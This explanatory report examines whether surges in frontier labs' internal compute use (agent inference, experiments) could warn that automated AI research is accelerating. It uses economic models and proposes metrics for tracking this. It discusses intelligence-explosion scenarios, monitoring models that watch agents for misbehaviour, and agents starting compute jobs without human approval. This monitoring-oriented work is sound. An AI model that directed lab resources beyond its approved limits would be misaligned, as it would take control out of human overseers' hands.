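# Surges in internal AI compute use as a warning that automated AI research is accelerating

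## What do AI labs use computing power for?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, use a great deal of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's main rivals include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind.

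Some of this compute now goes to AI systems that help build the next AI systems. They write code, launch experiments and repair broken runs inside the lab, often months before the public sees the resulting model. A jump in such use might therefore be a warning to outsiders that AI progress is speeding up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes the distribution of compute across a lab's activities among 14 metrics worth tracking, because automation could shift compute towards running models internally.

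### Units

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Labs rent or own the chips that do this arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and so they also count in GPU-hours: one chip in use for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between the two in a way that comes down to this:

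GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The peak is the chip's theoretical maximum speed, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. At those rates, 10^25 FLOP takes between 8 and 19 million GPU-hours, which costs $16 million to $37 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The same spending can therefore buy very different amounts of computation, which matters when reading a lab's accounts. Research experiments tend to have utilisation at the low end of this range because jobs fail, wait in queues or stop while someone looks for a bug.

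The easiest way to measure the use of a model already in service is to count tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. Labs charge outside customers by the token. Token counts measure compute only loosely, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. Some labs report their staff's use of AI in dollars "at API prices", meaning what a customer would have paid for the same tokens. This figure may differ from what the lab spent on chips.

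Counting chips is an even worse measure, because chips differ so much in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, another type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Electricity is also a poor measure of computing power. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025 when measured in gigawatts, from 0.6 to 1.9, but grew more than fourfold in H100-equivalents, from 386,000 to about 1.7 million.

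Even the H100-equivalent is a rough measure. Two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, and for some work those differences determine how well they perform. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Where the compute goes

Training a language model begins with pre-training, in which the model processes a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next token. This phase occupies a data centre for months. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 largely by scaling up pre-training, and Epoch AI estimates that the final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends of those ranges gives 86 million GPU-hours, and multiplying the high ends gives 396 million.

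Post-training makes the base model useful. It includes instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. It also includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI trained its o1 reasoning models this way. Epoch AI assumes that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate the compute used for training models from the compute used for running them, because much of the training consists of running the model to produce the many attempts it learns from.

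Labs then use compute to evaluate the models they have trained. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test run with every release, in which the new model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. (A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve 4x.) Evaluation used to take little compute, but a thorough test now needs a substantial amount, because tests of agents can run for a long time and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes how capable it appears.

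Experiments are the least visible use of computing power and, at least in the cases with public figures, a very large one. Before a lab commits a whole cluster to a final run, it trains smaller models, known in the industry as "derisking runs", to test whether an idea still works as the scale goes up. It also generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. Research compute here means all compute except what is used to serve customers, so it includes final runs and research agents.

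Inference is running a finished model to get output from it. Internal inference serves the lab's own staff and agents. At Anthropic, for instance, a Claude model checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs before the change goes in. External inference serves everyone else, such as the roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products. Agents use far more inference than people typing questions do. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent software OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in one month for 100 agents, or about $13,000 per agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The same model on the same chips could do either kind of inference, and only the lab knows who sent each request.

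### A research agent's working day

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the result to decide on the next command. A research agent does this with a lab's own code and chips.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to the training method helps. She describes the idea to an agent, which reads the existing code, writes the change and starts a small training run. The agent watches the run for signs of failure, and if the job crashes, it searches the logs, fixes the fault and starts again. It then compares the results with an earlier run and writes a summary, which she reads to decide whether the idea deserves a larger test. Meanwhile, she may have several other agents running, some of which have started agents of their own.

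That day is a composite of what labs report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tokens used by the company's research agents into six phases of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the tokens went to writing code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

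Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. These figures measure running time, and an hour of agent time could be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

Sometimes AI help is worth much more. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this work would normally have taken two to three days.

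Work of this sort draws on compute in two separate ways. The agent's own reading, reasoning and writing are internal inference. The training runs it launches are experiment compute, and they may take place on other chips, under another budget line, and go on for hours while the agent does nothing but check on them. In one Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents looked for ways in which a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, trained models to test them, shared findings and tried again, for 800 hours of agent time in total. The compute cost about $18,000, or some $22 per agent-hour, a single sum for the whole project. (The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, against 23% for two human researchers in about a week, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.)

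The split between inference and experiment compute varies widely with the task. An agent that reviews code uses almost only inference. An agent that types one short command to start a large training run uses very little inference but a lot of experiment compute. Measuring both agents' compute use therefore requires counting experiments as well as tokens.

### Automated AI research and the intelligence explosion

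Automated AI research means that AI systems carry out parts of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues divide that work into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing every stage, and labs are somewhere in between. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

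Automating AI research, unlike automating bookkeeping, improves the systems that do the work. AISI's *Technical primer* describes a potential loop in which better models take on more of the research, which in turn yields better models. People often call this process recursive self-improvement when it needs no humans. An intelligence explosion follows if each turn of the loop comes faster than the last, so that progress keeps accelerating. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

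AI could do most of the research and progress might still settle at a steady pace, either because each round of improvements is harder to find than the last or because experiments have to wait for chips. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible but say compute shortages could dampen it, and AISI calls the extent and speed of automation uncertain. Forecasts from inside the labs are bolder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, though his company has an obvious interest in the subject. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, sees the big companies jumping on a "hype train", but he cannot see Anthropic's internal work.

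### The gap before release

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that built it. It usually starts before the public release, and sometimes no general release follows. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the company surveyed 130 of them. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The company announced the model in April but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

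The delay can be longer for training. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 probably ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. The experiments that led up to the run took place even earlier.

The median OpenAI researcher used about $150 of agent inference a day in early July 2026 and about $600 by late August, with use climbing steeply from late July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that the steep climb began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The public saw the usage data on September 6, when OpenAI chose to publish it.

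Automated AI research will take place "almost entirely behind closed doors", as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts it. People who judge progress by released models see only the end of a long process. If that process speeds up, they may not find out until the faster research has produced its first results and staff have begun using them to produce more. But agents and experiments need chips as soon as they start running, and a lab has to track how its chips are used in order to allocate them. Those compute records might show the change before released models do.

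## Why would automated research change how much compute a lab uses?

The case for watching a lab's compute rests on five premises:

1. Labs use their strongest models internally before they release them.
2. Research agents consume inference, so automating research raises internal inference.
3. Automation produces more ideas, and more ideas call for more experiments.
4. The lab can get the extra compute, either by buying it or by moving it from other uses.
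5. More research input speeds up AI progress.

Compute use could soar even if more research input did not speed up progress, but the surge would not then be a warning of acceleration. If the lab could not get more compute, progress might speed up with little change in its total compute use.

### Testing the premises

Other labs also use new models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gathered experts in July 2025 to discuss automated AI research, and its report *When AI Builds AI* (2026) lists this practice among its main findings. This early use can be heavy. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), researchers testing GPT-5.6 before its release generated, on average, more than twice as many tokens a day as they ever had with GPT-5.5.

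Security rules can interrupt this pattern, because a lab may use a model less if it is dangerous. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that the unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI confined it to research environments with tighter security. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%.

Agents use inference compute whenever they run, but it is unclear how much they use compared with everything else in a lab. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share must have started below 1%, and the company did not say where it ended up. Use is also very uneven. In mid-August, a tenth of the people in OpenAI's research organisation were each using more than $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices,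 over ten times the median. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes employees who, by June, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using many agents in parallel. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for data on inference as a share of labs' research spending and found none.

It is much less certain that more ideas lead to more experiments. The number of experiments per experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise went along with the adoption of coding agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period. Agents may have given researchers more to test, or researchers with more chips may simply have run more tests. (There is a similar dispute over how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up is due to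 compute.)

Agents could raise the demand for experiments even at a lab that already has plenty of ideas. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a project can use only as much effort as people can divide, coordinate and recombine. A team of agents can keep track of more runs than one researcher can, which lets the same project use more compute at once. But a careful agent might also save compute by spotting a hopeless idea before anyone launches a run.

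Labs can shift compute between research projects very quickly. When Astra's allocation fell in August, the number of GPUs that OpenAI gave to other classes of model rose by 17% within the week, which offset about 85% of the drop. Taking compute from customers is harder because it costs revenue, and taking it from a final training run delays the next model. Buying more is harder still when demand is high. OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models is growing faster than capacity, and Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years.

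Most people agree that more research input speeds up progress at least somewhat, but they disagree about how much and whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its usage figures because researchers will spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that agents do worst.

### A model with two inputs

Suppose that research output depends on two things:

R = L^a × C^b

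Here R is the rate at which the lab produces research, L is research labour and C is experiment compute. Adding 1% more labour raises output by about a%, and adding 1% more compute raises it by about b%, where a and b are the exponents. If a and b add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the output. Economists call this equation a Cobb-Douglas function.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests a = 0.55 and b = 0.45 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. These numbers are his judgement, and he also finds a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. He uses "four times the labour" to mean that every employee does everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

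If AI multiplies labour by 4 while experiment compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. With the other exponents that Greenblatt considers plausible, it rises by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.6. An estimate from METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, fits the exponent of 0.55. Its author guesses that research at a lab will go twice as fast overall when researchers get a boost of around 3.5x, and 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

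Overall AI progress would speed up less than research output. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make training runs larger. On those figures, a fourfold gain in labour makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a 5.3-fold gain.

So far the lab has not used any more compute for experiments. Suppose it can buy compute at a constant price p, and that each unit of research output is worth v. It then chooses C to maximise

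v × L^a × C^b − p × C

and keeps buying until the last unit of compute adds exactly as much value as it costs. When a + b = 1, that happens where

v × b × (L ÷ C)^a = p

Only L has changed in this equation, so the lab has to keep L ÷ C where it was. If labour goes up 4-fold, the best amount of experiment compute also goes up 4-fold, and so does research output, since 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4. Any exponents that add up to 1 give the same result.

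This result depends heavily on the price of compute staying constant. If the price doubled while labour quadrupled, the lab would want only about 13% more compute than before, and output would rise 2.3-fold. If the price rose by more than a factor of 2.1, the lab would want less compute than it started with. A fixed research budget would also prevent the surge, because with Cobb-Douglas production the best split of spending between staff and compute doesn't change as staff become more productive. The model therefore predicts a surge in experiment compute only if a lab can afford more chips and buy them without driving up the price.

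This estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the agents. A lab that could not get more chips might have to take some from experiments. This would still be a good trade. If the agents took a tenth of the experiment compute and quadrupled labour, output would rise 2.04-fold instead of 2.14-fold. Even a lab with a fixed stock of chips has a strong reason to move compute into internal inference, though more efficient models could hide some of the shift.

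### Can thinking replace experiments?

Labour and compute might be substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other, because researchers with more time can design experiments better, choose among them more carefully and learn more from small runs. They might instead be complements, meaning that each needs the other, because someone eventually has to test an idea at scale and more thinking can't replace that test.

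Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A value above 1 means substitutes and a value below 1 means complements. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ is exactly 1. For other values, the formula with the same weights becomes

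R = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

This table gives the result when AI quadruples labour and compute stays fixed:

| σ | Research output | Value of one more unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.7x | 2.9x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1x | 2.1x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.4x | 1.6x |

When labour and compute are complements, the lab gains the least from its faster researchers and would gain the most from extra chips, so a compute bottleneck would give labs a stronger reason to acquire more compute. If the lab could buy as many chips as it wanted at a constant price, it would want four times as many in every row of the table.

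Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how labs have behaved. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. For each lab and year they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of the GPUs the lab was probably using and the compute that went into its models. If labs minimise their costs, then

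ln(C ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

and σ is the slope of the line that best fits the data.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ = 2.58 when they measure compute in FLOP, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But FLOP may be the wrong unit, because experiments have to grow with frontier models if their results are to hold for those models. Whitfill and Wu's other specification therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. This gives σ = −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and compute would be perfect complements, and extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

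The results differ because they measure the price of compute differently. Relative to wages, the price of a FLOP fell steeply, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose because models grew so quickly. Over the same period, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that labs readily used it in place of people, but if it was getting more expensive, it suggests that they could not do without it.

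Neither number can bear much weight, because there are only 27 observations and the inputs involve a lot of guesswork.

The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With a fixed ratio, the number of frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, and the second equation uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. They also treat all labour as alike, although AI might make researchers faster or better as well as increase their number.

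### Would progress keep accelerating?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automated research could keep speeding up AI progress even if a lab never got another chip. Once AI can do all of AI research, a lab could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and the better algorithms they found would make the next ones more capable and reduce the compute needed to run them. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that it is probably growing faster than the research effort behind it. In their model, this is enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, even as improvements become harder to find. They call this a software intelligence explosion and think it could produce dramatically better systems within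 months.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite, that researchers must wait for experiments however many of them a lab has. Davidson reconstructs their argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the same kind of formula as above. If labour and compute have equal weight and ρ is −0.4, which makes them complements with σ at about 0.7, then even unlimited labour could make software progress only about 6 times as fast as today. This limit depends heavily on ρ, and the economic estimates Davidson reports, from −1.2 to −0.15, put it anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace. At 100 times, the bottleneck would hardly matter, since a year's research at today's pace would take less than four days.

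Whitfill and Wu show that the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If labour and compute are complements, compute caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed team of humans could have set it off. They find this implausible. If the two are substitutes, an explosion needs only sufficiently high returns to research, which they consider possible.

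In response to the bottleneck objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument works if small experiments are informative enough. It fails if experiments have to grow with the frontier model, because the lab will use the same efficiency gains to train a more capable model. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, provides evidence that scale matters. It reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training came from innovations whose benefits grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that a lab must test such an algorithm at many scales to learn how much it helps.

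In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the usual amount of compute but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that if this lab would make far less progress than a real one, a lab with many fast automated researchers should make far more. The comparison is useful, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Losing researchers could slow a lab greatly even if adding more would barely help, just as a fully staffed fleet of lorries would suffer from losing drivers but gain very little from extra ones.

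Some forecasts assume the compute bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which a software-only explosion is impossible and the length of the tasks AI can do grows in proportion to the growth of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, have since tried to work out how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

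- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5

The condition holds if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold boost that Anthropic's staff reported from Claude and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is rising.

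In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration very loose. They list bottlenecks in data, training compute, inference and experiments that could cut an acceleration short, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. CSET adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works.

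### What each view predicts for compute use

If compute is the bottleneck, research compute and progress should rise together. A lab with faster researchers would try hard to get more chips, and without them its progress could not speed up very much. Flat research compute would then be some evidence that progress is not accelerating much.

If a software intelligence explosion is possible, progress could accelerate on the chips a lab already has, so flat research compute is not reassuring. Eth and Davidson warn that measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated, and they recommend monitoring labs' research progress and their most powerful internal systems.

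The views also differ on how a lab would divide its research compute once agents did nearly all the research labour. Suppose the agents became four times as productive per chip while total research compute stayed fixed. With σ = 2, the lab should quadruple the ratio of agent inference to experiment compute, because thinking now takes less compute and can readily replace testing. With σ = 0.5, it should halve the ratio, because it has more ideas than it can test and needs the chips for experiments. With σ = 1, the ratio should stay the same. These results follow from the formula above.

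We cannot tell these cases apart using today's figures. Agents are still taking over work from people, so internal inference should rise from its low starting point on either view, and both sides would expect OpenAI's 100-fold increase.

The share of research spending that goes to inference also affects whether progress accelerates. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the gain in research effort per index point equals this share times a multiplier, which they estimate at 0.15 to 0.3 from rather old studies. Inference would need to be at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. The same arithmetic implies that inference was already 29% to 58% of spending when Anthropic's staff were gaining 9% a point, yet Cunningham and colleagues believe the share is still low. Either the reported boost is too high or the multiplier is too low. If the multiplier is higher, a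 smaller share would be enough to reach the threshold. Labs could help show which figure is wrong by publishing how much they spend on inference for research.

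## Which figures could serve as the warning?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, two of which measure compute directly. Metric 12 is the distribution of compute usage, meaning how many FLOP a lab uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference and for serving customers. Metric 13 is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute.

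Chan and colleagues rate each metric for feasibility and for sensitivity, meaning how much it would reveal. They rate the feasibility of metric 12 as moderate to high. Labs probably already track their compute closely, both to control costs and to book dedicated hardware for pre-training runs months ahead. Sorting jobs into categories is harder, and if labs sort them differently, outsiders can't compare the results. Sensitivity is high, because the breakdown would show rivals how much compute a lab has and how productive its research is. The capital share is easier to produce, since accountants already separate compute from wages, and its sensitivity is only moderate, but it reveals much less about automation.

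A recent case supports the high rating. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the removed information could speed up other developers. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measurements, so a lab can evidently publish at least a coarse breakdown.

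Chan and colleagues describe many of their metrics as lagging indicators, because these measure automation that has already happened, and they do not present the metrics as an early warning. But a metric that lags behind automation can still change before developers release the models that the automation helps to produce.

### An invented lab

Suppose a lab counts its compute in units of 5 million H100-hours, so that a unit costs $10 million at $2 an hour. The lab uses 100 units in the first quarter, about what 230,000 H100s supply in three months, and 150 units in the second.

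| Use | First quarter | Second quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 | 25 | 1.25x |
| Post-training | 15 | 22 | 1.5x |
| Experiments | 25 | 40 | 1.6x |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 1.0x |
| Internal inference | 5 | 18 | 3.6x |
| External inference | 30 | 40 | 1.3x |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 1.5x |

Growth of 1.5x a quarter in the total would not alarm anyone, because it comes to about 5x a year, which is not far above the growth at real labs. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, or about 1.4x and 1.3x a quarter.

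Experiments would not attract much attention either. They took 15 of the 50 extra units, more than any other use, but their share of the total only rose from 25% to 27%. Internal inference started with just 5 units and took 13 of the extra ones, which raised its share from 5% to 12%.

### Internal inference

A lab measures internal inference by adding up the GPU-hours used by every model it runs for its own staff and agents. A rise means that they are running models more, or running larger ones.

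The figure signals automated research only if it excludes staff's other uses of AI. OpenAI found that the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Over the same months, output tokens rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. A figure for the whole company's internal inference would include all of these uses. A lab also has to decide how to classify the compute used by models that monitor its agents for misbehaviour. These models use more compute as the agents do more, but do no research themselves. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that labs log each job's GPU-hours by type, separating monitoring, internal inference and external inference.

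Use per researcher is easier to publish, but the median can miss most of the compute. In August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's research organisation each used more than $7,000 a day. Spread across the whole organisation, that is at least $700 a day per person, which is more than the median person's entire use. By November the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). To estimate total compute from a per-person figure, outsiders need the mean and the number of people.

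OpenAI also compares the hours its agents run with the hours its people work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that such comparisons are no longer informative, or soon won't be, because agents work so fast and consume so much that they inflate any ratio of AI work to human work. They point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, which involved running around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, this one project took about 110,000 eight-hour workdays of agent time. Such a project would also raise a lab's internal inference, even though it is mathematics rather than AI research.

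Inflated ratios are less of a problem for detecting a change than for measuring how much research AI does. If agent hours overstate the work by the same factor every month, their growth is still meaningful. Their growth can mislead when the factor changes, for instance because a new agent tool starts ten helpers where the old one started two.

### Internal against external inference

The next candidate is a ratio:

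internal GPU-hours ÷ external GPU-hours

In the invented lab, the ratio rises from 5 ÷ 30, or 0.17, to 18 ÷ 40, or 0.45. Chan and colleagues recommend this comparison because it could help distinguish automation from company growth. If the lab had only grown by half, the figures would have gone from 5 and 30 to 7.5 and 45, and the ratio would have stayed at 0.17.

The ratio can also change because external use changes. Chan and colleagues note that the balance between internal and external use could depend heavily on the market and on what investors want. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Rapid growth in customer use could keep the ratio flat even if staff used far more inference. If a lab lost a third of its external use, the ratio would rise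 by half with no change in the lab's research. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires the figures for both internal and external use.

Dividing internal inference by research compute gives a share that does not depend on customer use. In the example, research compute (everything except external inference) rises from 70 to 110 units, and internal inference rises from 7% to 16% of it. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a similar figure and could not find it. However, a large pre-training run will lower the share for as long as the run lasts.

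### Counting experiments

Experiment compute is the number of experiments multiplied by the average GPU-hours per experiment, and an experiment's GPU-hours are the number of GPUs it uses multiplied by the hours it runs. The invented lab's 1.6-fold rise could come from running 1.6 times as many experiments of the same size. It could also come from running four times as many experiments that each use 40% as much compute, as one might expect if agents were testing lots of small ideas. Or the lab might have run the same number of experiments, each using 1.6 times as much compute because its frontier model has grown. Only the first two would suggest that researchers are testing more ideas, so a lab should report the number of experiments, the GPUs used per experiment and the duration of each, as well as total experiment compute.

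OpenAI publishes a trend in experiments per active experimenter:

number of experiments ÷ number of people who ran at least one

A rise means that the people who run experiments are running more of them. But the number of people who run experiments can grow too. Suppose 100 people run 10 experiments each, and then agents make it easy enough that 200 people run 8 each. The total rises by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600, while the number per experimenter falls by 20%. Dividing by everyone in the research organisation would avoid this problem.

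OpenAI's November 2026 report lists experiments among the outputs of research, along with lines of code and a score for model capability. For someone monitoring compute, experiments are more of an input, because runs that teach researchers nothing use as many chips as useful ones.

It also matters who launches the experiments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, regard the degree to which AI is accelerating AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, and they recommend that labs develop standardised ways to monitor it. (Language models did most of the drafting, with human researchers directing and checking.) One figure a lab could monitor is the share of experiment compute that AI launches:

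GPU-hours of experiments launched by AI ÷ GPU-hours of all experiments

"Launched by AI" needs a strict definition, because AI can launch experiments with very different degrees of autonomy. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, contains a five-level scale for the automation of experiments. At level 1, humans design and launch everything, with some AI help on code and on reading the results. At level 2, AI launches experiments from fixed templates and tries a preset list of settings. At level 3, it designs routine experiments and changes the plan when something goes wrong, but refers major failures and budget changes to people. At level 4, it gets a goal and a resource limit and runs one experiment after another by itself. At level 5, it also picks the research questions and allocates the resources.

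AI could launch a very high share of a lab's experiments at level 2, where it does little more than an ordinary script. The count would be a better sign of automated research if it started at level 3, where AI designs the experiment. Even then, two labs could easily classify the same run differently, because a person and an agent often design a run together.

### Compute that AI directs

The share of research compute directed by AI takes in more than experiments:

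GPU-hours of research jobs that AI chose and started without human approval ÷ GPU-hours of all research jobs

Suppose agents in the invented lab chose and started 2 of the 25 units of experiments in the first quarter and 10 of the 40 in the second, and no other work. The share rises from 2 ÷ 70, or 3%, to 10 ÷ 110, or 9%. A rise means AI is deciding more of what the lab tries, which is a stronger sign of automation than AI writing more code at a researcher's request.

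This measure has a ceiling as long as people approve the big training runs. Even if agents had started every experiment in the second quarter, the share would have been only 36%. A share well above that would mean AI had begun to decide on training runs as well.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a slightly different measure, the compute that agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. This is a limit, and actual use could be far below it. Both are worth tracking because a lab might raise the limit before agents begin to use the extra compute, which would make the limit the earlier signal. Chan and colleagues' metric 14, a list of what AI systems may do with and without human approval, would show whether agents are allowed to start training runs, though they warn that written permissions may not match practice.

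### Compute as a share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define the capital share as

compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

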